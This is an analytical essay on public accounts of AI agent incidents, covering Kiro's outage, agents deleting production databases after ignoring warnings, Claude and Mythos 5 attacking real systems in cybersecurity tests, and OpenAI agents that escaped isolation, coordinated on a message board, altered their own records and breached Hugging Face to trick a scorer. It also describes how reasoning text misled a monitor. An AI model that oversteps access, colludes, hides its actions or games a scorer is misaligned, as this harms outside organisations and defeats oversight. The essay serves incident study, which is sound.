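Amazon both sells and uses Kiro, its coding agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, had let Kiro make changes that led to a 13-hour outage in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers using it, and AWS did not require a second person to review the changes.

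Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. The company added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Amazon denies the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage involving an AI tool. Its reply doesn't describe what Kiro did, so it neither confirms nor rebuts the report that the agent chose to delete and recreate a system.

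Amazon argued that the same access problem could arise with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. Gizmodo answered that a person could have made the error, but an AI agent did. Neither argument shows how much the agent mattered. Suppose an engineer with this excessive access would wrongly delete a running system in one task out of 10,000, and the agent in one out of 500. The same access problem would then be 20 times as dangerous with the agent. Amazon could estimate both rates by giving engineers and Kiro similar tasks in a copy of the system.

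Both "user error" and a poor decision by the agent, Kiro, could have contributed to the outage. Narrower access would probably have prevented it, and so would a different action by Kiro. The broad access and Kiro's action therefore both count as contributing factors under Annex 13, the standard for air accident investigations. The new peer review addresses both, because a reviewer can catch a bad plan from either an engineer or an agent.

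### Who can change what?

The PocketOS deletion is the clearest example of divided responsibility, because four companies each controlled part of the system. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

| Company | What it could change | Cause it named in public |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the deployer | Where it stores credentials, and whether it keeps backups elsewhere | Cursor's safeguards and Railway's design |
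| Cursor, vendor of the agent tool | Approval steps and blocks on destructive commands | No known statement at the time |
| Railway, vendor of the storage | Deletion delays, credentials and backups | The customer's powerful credential, its own missing delay and the agent's interpretation |
| Anthropic, developer of the model | Training | No known statement at the time |

The deployer cited permissions and backups, while the storage vendor cited the customer's credential and a gap of its own. Amazon responded as a vendor, pointing to how users configured the tool, even though those users were its own engineers. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a spokesperson as saying that users "need to configure which actions Kiro can take" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Replit is the exception, since its chief executive accepted that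 the platform should have made the deletion impossible.

Abdelwahab comes closest to explaining the agent's decision. He writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database, and that it took deletion for a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. But he then attributes this to the nature of a "next word predictor", as if every model would have done the same. Railway could test that by giving other models the same task. If they usually stopped and asked for a valid credential, the explanation would have to include something particular to this model or to the way Cursor ran it.

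### Why a deployer can reasonably stop at permissions

A deployer can change an agent's permissions but not its training, and a narrower credential works whether the agent was confused or had learned to finish tasks no matter what. The agent at Replit ignored eleven warnings, but it could not have deleted live data if it had lacked a connection to it. Crane draws the same lesson when he calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

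Vendors can protect many customers at once. Railway's 48-hour delay now protects every company that deletes a volume through the same route, including when its own staff make the mistake. The delay would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. It would help less if the deleted volume held an archive that nobody opens for a month.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) goes further and calls such cases "tool failures" rather than agent failures. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools, and has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. Better tools would have prevented all three incidents or made them much less serious. But a permission can only rule out actions that the agent never needs. If a company uses an agent to clear out old volumes, it has to let the agent delete some, and the agent still has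 to choose the right ones. An approval step would help only if the approver knew which volumes the company still needed.

Confirmation steps have a similar weakness. Crane wants confirmation for destructive commands, but if confirming only means typing the volume's name, an agent can do that as easily as a person can. He therefore specifies a step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as replying to a text message. This would stop an agent that was wrong about what the volume held, unless the person who received the message made the same mistake.

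### What the developer doesn't learn

When a company responds to an incident only by fixing its own permissions, the harm from leaving the agent's behaviour unchanged falls mainly on other companies. If 10,000 companies use agents built on the same model, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing data because the agent uses access it shouldn't, they can expect 100 such losses a year in total. A company that completely fixes its own permissions lowers that total by 0.01. If the developer makes the behaviour only 10% less common, and losses fall in proportion, it prevents ten losses a year.

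To do that, the developer needs the instructions, the files the agent read, the replies from other systems and the sequence of actions, so that it can rerun the decision and look for the same behaviour in other tasks. A report that blames a powerful credential gives the developer almost nothing to work with. None of the public statements on the three incidents mentions sending such a record to the model's developer. Someone may have sent one privately, and a developer can also discover the behaviour in its own tests.

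Deployers have good reasons to hesitate. The record may contain customers' data or working credentials, and removing them takes time. It may also be unclear which company has the full record. PocketOS had Crane's conversation with the agent and Railway had the deletion request, but Cursor may have held instructions that neither could see.

Similar incidents have kept happening. Crane cites a Cursor bug from December 2025, in which an agent acknowledged an order not to run anything and then ran more commands. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in less than two minutes. The article's summary calls this "a classic case of FAFO", slang for suffering the consequences of a foolish risk. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* points to the agent's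 access to a production server.

These cases show that a warning about permissions at one company doesn't reliably protect the next. They aren't evidence that agents are getting worse, because they reached the press for their dramatic losses and, like the ten-incident analysis, come without a count of uneventful runs. Nor are they evidence that one fault in training explains them all, since they involve different tools.

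### How liability and reputation affect the cause a company names

None of the main public accounts is an independent investigation. Crane wrote his while his customers were still without their data, and mentioned that he had contacted lawyers. A company considering a legal claim has reason to emphasise its suppliers' failures and say little about its own lack of separate backups. Railway's account promotes the company's agent products, and Abdelwahab says he isn't criticising agents or the people who build with them. These motives don't make either account false, but they gave each company reason to favour some true causes over others.

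Amazon had a product and an adoption target to protect, as well as the reputation of one service. It sells Kiro by subscription, and its leaders wanted 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Blaming "user error" threatens neither. Amazon published its explanation about two months after the outage, on the day the newspaper's report had spent seven hours at the top of the news site Techmeme, according to GeekWire. Amazon was responding to an accusation, which may be why it focused on whether AI was to blame.

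A dispute over Amazon's shopping site the following month shows how someone can remove a cause from a document about an incident. Fortune (2026) reports that the site had four serious incidents in one week and that Amazon called engineers to a meeting about them. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note listed "novel GenAI usage" without fully established safeguards among the contributing factors. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites a CNBC report that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

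Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", and that Amazon's systems had let an engineering team's error spread too far. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) criticizes both of Amazon's rebuttals and describes the company as "coping" rather than informing. Amazon may have deleted the suspected cause from the document because it was an early guess that the evidence didn't support, or it may have done so to protect a product. Outsiders can't tell which without the incident records. Amazon could have made this easier to judge by leaving the suspected cause in the document and adding the evidence against it.

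Admissions against a company's own interest deserve more weight. Railway had nothing to gain by conceding that its system deleted volumes immediately and that its credential choices were unclear. SaaStr's admission about the shared database and Amazon's about the spread of an error are credible for the same reason. Such admissions can still be incomplete, because a company may willingly concede a gap it has already closed. A vendor will find it harder to concede that its agent makes bad decisions, because it can't promise customers that the next update will fix the problem.

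## Why did Anthropic change its explanation of the Claude incidents?

Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to a mistake in the test environment. Six weeks later, in September 2026, it conceded that Claude had made bad decisions, which AI developers rarely admit about their own models. Both reports cover the same incidents, so comparing them indicates what the first one missed.

### July: a mistake in the test environment

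Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic had searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for anything similar and found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

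All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and neither company noticed.

Each incident involved a different model. Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four of its runs, it recognised that the company was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in its reasoning, Mythos 5 wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year. An internal research model broke into a third company's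 systems and stopped once it realised that they were real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its test. Anthropic argued that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and that the instructions made this belief arguably reasonable. The report lists measures that could have helped, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the runs live, and reviewing the logs more thoroughly.

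This is a careful version of missing-control attribution, since Anthropic also promised more training and wrote that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour. But all three models met the same gap and only one stopped, so the gap can't explain that difference. The incidents alone couldn't establish that the models were the reason either, because the models also had different tasks. Anthropic acknowledged this, but still found it encouraging that the most recent model had behaved best.

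### September: testing what Claude said it believed

Anthropic began to change its explanation within a month. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, named two alignment problems alongside the operational failure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, withdrew the July report's central claim. It says "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only evidence was what Claude had said. Anthropic had published the July report six days after finding the incidents, and it now says its wish to disclose them quickly limited the analysis.

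Haste also led Anthropic to miss a set of runs with internet access in its July search, which it discovered in August while collecting records for METR. These runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving the early version of Opus 4.6 in Bouke's audit that kept trying to abandon its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. This search found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

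Anthropic calls the two alignment problems biased reasoning and recklessness. A model reasons in a biased way when it interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. It is reckless when it keeps trying to solve its task even though doing so could cause harm.

Anthropic tested for bias by showing each reply that Mythos 5 had received from outside systems, without context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies classified 79% of the replies as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described them that way about 1% of the time.

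That gap is less damning than it looks, because Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation and the copies didn't see that context. Suppose the instructions made the model 99% sure it was in a simulation, and each realistic reply was four times as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. One reply would move the odds of a real internet from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4%, and the model could reasonably keep saying "simulated". Five independent replies would move them to 1,024:99, or about 91%. The replies in the incident weren't fully independent, but there were hundreds of them, and Mythos 5 never seriously revisited its conclusion.

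The resampling results are harder to dismiss. Anthropic reran the model from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, after editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Unlike in the deleted-volume example, the stated belief changed and the behaviour did not, so the belief probably wasn't causing the behaviour.

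When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original approach, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Mythos 5's answers to questions were also unreliable. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Mythos 5 acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers shortly after choosing its plan, but almost never by the time it published the software. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read (27% versus 13%). An investigator who had asked the agent only once, at the end, would have reached July's explanation.

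Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the tools' output gave some indication that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, which is consistent with the caution Karvonen and colleagues recommend.

### One gap, several kinds of bad judgment

The tests also showed differences between models that July's explanation had grouped together. Opus 4.7 already treated its target as real, so further evidence of that made little difference. When Anthropic added a record of a long-established business, the model still acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. When Anthropic instead added a notice that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read information. A note from the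 operator prohibiting access reduced the figure to zero.

Opus 4.7 was therefore wrong about what it was allowed to do, which a deployer can easily correct. No fix that simple would have worked for Mythos 5. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A company that puts its rules in the opening instructions of a long task may be relying on them long after they have lost most of their effect. In the deleted-volume example, this is another reason to include the rule in the storage system's reply to a delete command.

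The most uncomfortable result is that the research model's decision to stop, which had been the best news in July, may well have been luck. Anthropic reran the model from the moment it recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. If every further ten actions had carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

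The same model would have given up earlier if it could. Its assigned target had shut down partway through the run, and it had no way to abandon the task. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model report a broken environment and leave without penalty, the model did so every time, within four turns of finding the target gone. Opus 4.6 had tried to leave and couldn't. A working exit might have prevented two of the four incidents. But an exit helps only if the agent chooses to use it, so investigators would have to study the agent's behaviour to know whether to recommend one.

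### Are newer models better?

The July report had suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. To test this, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31%, and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

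The two newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5, but the full results don't fit a steady improvement. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, respectively. Something seems to have been wrong with Mythos 5 in particular.

Anthropic cautions against relying much on the exact percentages. The AI system that ran the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they had said that something about the situation was fake, and in these exercises they were right. Treating a simulated person badly does no harm, but the habit is still worrying because an agent that has it must tell simulation from reality correctly every time, and Mythos 5 had already got it wrong.

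### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic then searched the training of Mythos 5 for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms of this reasoning appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% later, so training didn't seem to reward it directly. In about one episode in 4,000, Mythos 5 excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that the website or program was simulated. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution wasn't available.

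The search found that Anthropic had chosen between two trained versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded on them only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the other version's training because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found this second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now says that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

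Leveson's method is designed to find decisions like the choice between the two versions. The people who made that choice relied on feedback that couldn't have revealed the problem, because Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed real and simulated signals and had no permitted solution. But employees could notice at once that a model was annoying to use, which created the kind of pressure Rasmussen described. The July report could not have identified this decision because it took Claude's belief as given and looked for what had made it false.

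Anthropic supports its diagnosis with an experiment. It took a version of Mythos 5 from the middle of training and continued training it with more of these alignment exercises. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The released model scored about 4.1.

This is decent evidence that the exercises reduce biased reasoning, but biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale, yet it took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often in the simulated exercises. Recklessness may explain some of the difference. Skill may too, because a more capable model has more ways to carry out a bad plan.

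### What each explanation led Anthropic to change

| Report | Main explanation | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | A misconfigured test environment | More monitoring of test runs, better investigation tools and closer checks on outside partners |
| 31 August | Weak operational security and two alignment problems | A live monitor that blocks escape attempts, new rules for partners and stricter review of training tasks |
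| 9 September | Biased reasoning and recklessness, exposed by the misconfiguration | New tests before release, including impossible tasks, more alignment training and monitors that are harder to mislead |

The changes follow the explanations closely, as Lundberg and colleagues would have predicted. Some of the August rules are ordinary controls that also take the agent's judgment into account. Partners must confirm that every exercise has a solution and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. If such a claim turns out to be false, as it did here, the model has to work out what else might be false.

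One of Anthropic's tests shows how a purely operational fix could have failed. An existing monitor that reads records after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning text led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that text removed, it flagged about 50%. An investigator with a list of controls would have marked monitoring as present, but the monitor was not independent of the model's caution, since the same bad reasoning defeated both.

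Anthropic kept much of its July explanation. It still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and it still calls the configuration error the proximate cause. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests. The cybersecurity filters on its released models, which it had switched off for these evaluations, would have blocked the three incidents it tested. A company that could act on only one of the two reports would have been right to choose July's. That would have closed the gap in isolation, but the company would still have had a model that was likely to exploit the next gap.

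### A British case in which the internet was open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own the same week. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused.

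Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to measure what they could do, whereas in the earlier incidents the access resulted from a misconfiguration. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider this access as the models became more capable. Anthropic's July explanation, that a false statement about the internet had misled the model, doesn't apply to these runs.

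An investigator could still list missing controls. AISI mentions that it had no purpose-built live monitoring and gave no instruction against deceiving people. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. That is fair as advice, though AISI's general security monitoring did raise the alarm. But as with the ten incidents out of ten, it doesn't work as an explanation unless someone also counts the unmonitored tests that went well.

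AISI also looked at the agent, Mythos 5. Some of its prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, which could push a model towards forbidden ones, but Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated further for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its own work and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly agreed that an attack would harm someone, but when they let it continue its task in a simulation, it attacked in every run. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

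This is a worse result than Anthropic's, where one clear sentence kept the model off its original route. The momentum Anthropic found may explain the difference. Anthropic's sentence came early in the model's plan, in the latest reply it had received, whereas AISI's additions were in a summary of work the model had nearly finished.

The two groups' figures for newer models also differ widely. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were above 30%, although it counted a broader range of harmful actions. Mythos 5 did worst in both sets of tests, so that finding is fairly solid, but neither set gives a reliable rate for the other two. Those two models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested,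 which may partly explain why they behaved better.

The British case also qualifies Anthropic's reassurance in September that Claude had never tried to hide its actions or coordinate with other agents in the company's four incidents. Anthropic said that report did not cover the AISI incident, but AISI had already described Mythos 5 doing both. One agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, and one left public messages that later agents found and used. In *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire (2026) describes the model's conduct in that test as severe overreach and dishonesty.

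Neither organisation has concluded that better-behaved models would make isolation unnecessary. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, and since the incident it has required testers to justify internet access.

### What has METR found?

METR had apparently not published its investigation of the Claude incidents by early December 2026. Anthropic announced a signed agreement in September that gives METR eight weeks, which the two can extend, and wide access to transcripts. It also lets employees share confidential information with METR. AISI is giving METR its transcripts too. Irregular told Axios in July that it was also investigating (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

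METR has since published two other reports on Anthropic, but neither examines the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own August document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic might also remove evidence from a report on the incidents, because the remaining questions are about how it trained Mythos 5, and those details are commercially valuable.

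Anthropic chose which experiments to run and relied heavily on language models to grade them, without checking every grade by hand. As an outside investigator, METR could independently regrade a sample. It could also interview the people who chose between the two versions of Mythos 5 about what they knew of the risks and how much the release schedule mattered.

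## What did the reports on OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face explain, and what did they leave out?

The OpenAI disclosure that preceded Anthropic's July report described a larger incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Agents that should have been isolated left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

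Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

Two reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one with help from outside advisers. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came from METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety.

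### A repair that held for less than two days

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents, as its own timeline makes clear.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | It reports no action |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
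| 4 to 7 July | Heavy use by agents knocked out a shared internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | It rebuilt the service, withdrew a credential the agents shared, blocked the weak points and resumed the tests |
| From 8 July | Agents found a new route to the internet and set up a new message board | It noticed nothing unusual until another alert on 19 July |

The repair worked as intended, and three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But by just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, less than two days after the service came back, agents had found a previously unknown weakness.

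On 6 July, an investigator could have ticked off every item on a list of controls, but the repair had left the same service, tasks and models in place. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access. The model may therefore have learned to look for both, and closing one route could not undo that learning.

The message board made every remaining gap more dangerous. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1-in-1,200 chance of finding a way out. If they are isolated, one agent gets out on average. If they share what they find, there is a 63% chance that all 1,200 can get out, so the average rises to about 760.

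One case can't show whether repairing gaps one at a time works. If such repairs hold nine times in ten, a company that makes 20 of them should expect two to fail, and outsiders will hear mainly about those two. This repair was also a weak example of that approach. On 20 July OpenAI cut off the agents' access to the service, and it later removed the service from the environment. If it had done so on 6 July, the agents would have lost the route they used two days later, though they might have found another. The sequence does show that fixing every known gap isn't enough to make it safe to restart an unchanged test.

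### Causes beyond the failed controls

OpenAI's report also examines the tasks, the models' persistence and their training. In its own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

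This figure is much better evidence of a cause than the count of ten incidents out of ten, because it has a comparison group. Part of the difference may be because an agent that solves its task has no further reason to post.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. If both figures are right, models had presumably found unintended ways to produce correct answers to some of the impossible tasks.

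Persistence gave the agents more time to look for such routes. The longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. OpenAI had given some of them much larger budgets than its customers get, to measure the most they could do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how persistence also gave a long-running model that staff used internally more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access to that model until it had added better monitoring and controls.

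Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It accessed the original, copied it and received the reward. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed beyond their permitted limits. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

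This evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI searched old reasoning text for behaviour it already knew about, and it does not report retraining the model without the faulty rewards. Anthropic had at least tested whether extra training reduced biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events. Its other disclosures give some reason to doubt this. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the British test that began on 25 July. The test ran in a different environment, so the gaps in OpenAI's own environment can't explain those actions. However, two actions are not many, and the test allowed internet access.

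### Which causes did OpenAI's changes address?

The table sorts OpenAI's main changes by cause and grades them roughly on the hospitals' scale of action strength.

| Cause | Change | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could leave the environment | Virtual machines and two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work | Stronger |
| Agents could use a shared service to communicate | Removal of the service from the research environment | Stronger |
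| Nobody noticed for days | Monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, then alert staff | Intermediate |
| Staff let a suspicious run continue | Rules on when to escalate and who can stop a run | Weaker, until runs can stop automatically |
| Training had rewarded similar behaviour | Penalties for unsafe behaviour and thresholds for intervening during training | Hard to grade, since the scale was made for people |
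| Some tasks had no known solution | Withdrawal of ExploitGym | Stronger, but only for this one test |
| Agents kept trying for a long time | No limit in the plan | None |

The strongest changes in OpenAI's plan address the ways agents can get out, but the plan has no general measure for finding impossible tasks before agents encounter them, even though OpenAI traces much of the incident to such tasks. Anthropic now requires its partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution. OpenAI says it is difficult to ensure that every problem is solvable at the scale of its training, but it could at least flag any task that no model has solved and give agents less time on it.

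The Stack's *OpenAI took a two week break from training new models* reports that OpenAI reviewed its monitoring, alignment and security during an earlier pause, in August. It suggests that better safeguards in any of the three might have prevented the incident. There is still reason to fix the tasks as well, because impossible tasks lead agents to test the barriers more often.

### Would OpenAI's other safeguards have caught the agents?

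OpenAI wasn't using certain safeguards from its commercial products. It says that those products' filters would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, and that a second model, which reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. In early experiments, the products' instructions and software also made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

OpenAI could not realistically have used the filters, because they block hacking and it was trying to measure how well the models could hack. An investigator who listed the filters as a missing control would in effect be recommending that the test not take place.

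The product instructions are a better candidate, because testers can tell an agent to stay within bounds and still measure its skill. But a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so an even hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven. Those seven would have achieved less without hundreds of helpers, but a single agent found both the first working credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's systems.

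OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) raises the objection that reasoning text can mislead. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that text.

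However, OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, so catching this incident is an easy test of that monitoring. OpenAI also doesn't report a false-alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of 20,000 runs, staff have to review 200 false alarms, the same number as the daily prompts that staff switched off in the deleted-volume example.

An alert also has to lead to action. The alert on 27 June was genuine, but staff investigated it and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff are expected to pause a run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they should have paused the June run by that standard.

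### What could METR and Redwood investigate?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed.

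The agreement did not allow the outside investigators to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. They therefore could not check OpenAI's claim that training had reinforced the behaviour. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

The investigators had planned a single two-day visit, but their evidence improved greatly over further visits. By the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied more, and the final set of about 1,300 covered more than 90% of the activity on the main message board. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had altered some records of their own actions, which affected about 7% of the transcripts.

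The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

They also had no access to the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model's decisions as Anthropic had rerun Mythos 5's. A company could keep such a model in a sealed environment where investigators can replay the incident.

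### What were the agents looking for at Hugging Face?

OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their main message board, agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes METR and Redwood as saying the agents attacked mainly "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it".

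The evidence favours METR and Redwood's view, but not decisively. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and say the two motives were often hard to separate.

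The remedy depends on who is right about the agents' main goal. If it was to find solutions, OpenAI should write new tasks whose solutions nobody has published. If it was to understand the scorer, new tasks would help only if the agents couldn't work out the answers to those too.

The agents also wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer checked how they had obtained their answers. Telling them that it didn't might have removed their main reason for the attack. But they could then have submitted answers without solving the tasks, and OpenAI might have recorded hundreds of hacking successes that never happened. It would be better to check how agents reach their answers and let them report a task as impossible without penalty. When Anthropic gave its research model a similar option, the model used it every time.

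OpenAI could test the two explanations on GPT-5.6 Sol in a secure copy of the environment. It could give one group of agents a full description of the scorer, give a second group published solutions to study, and count how many agents in each group try to leave.

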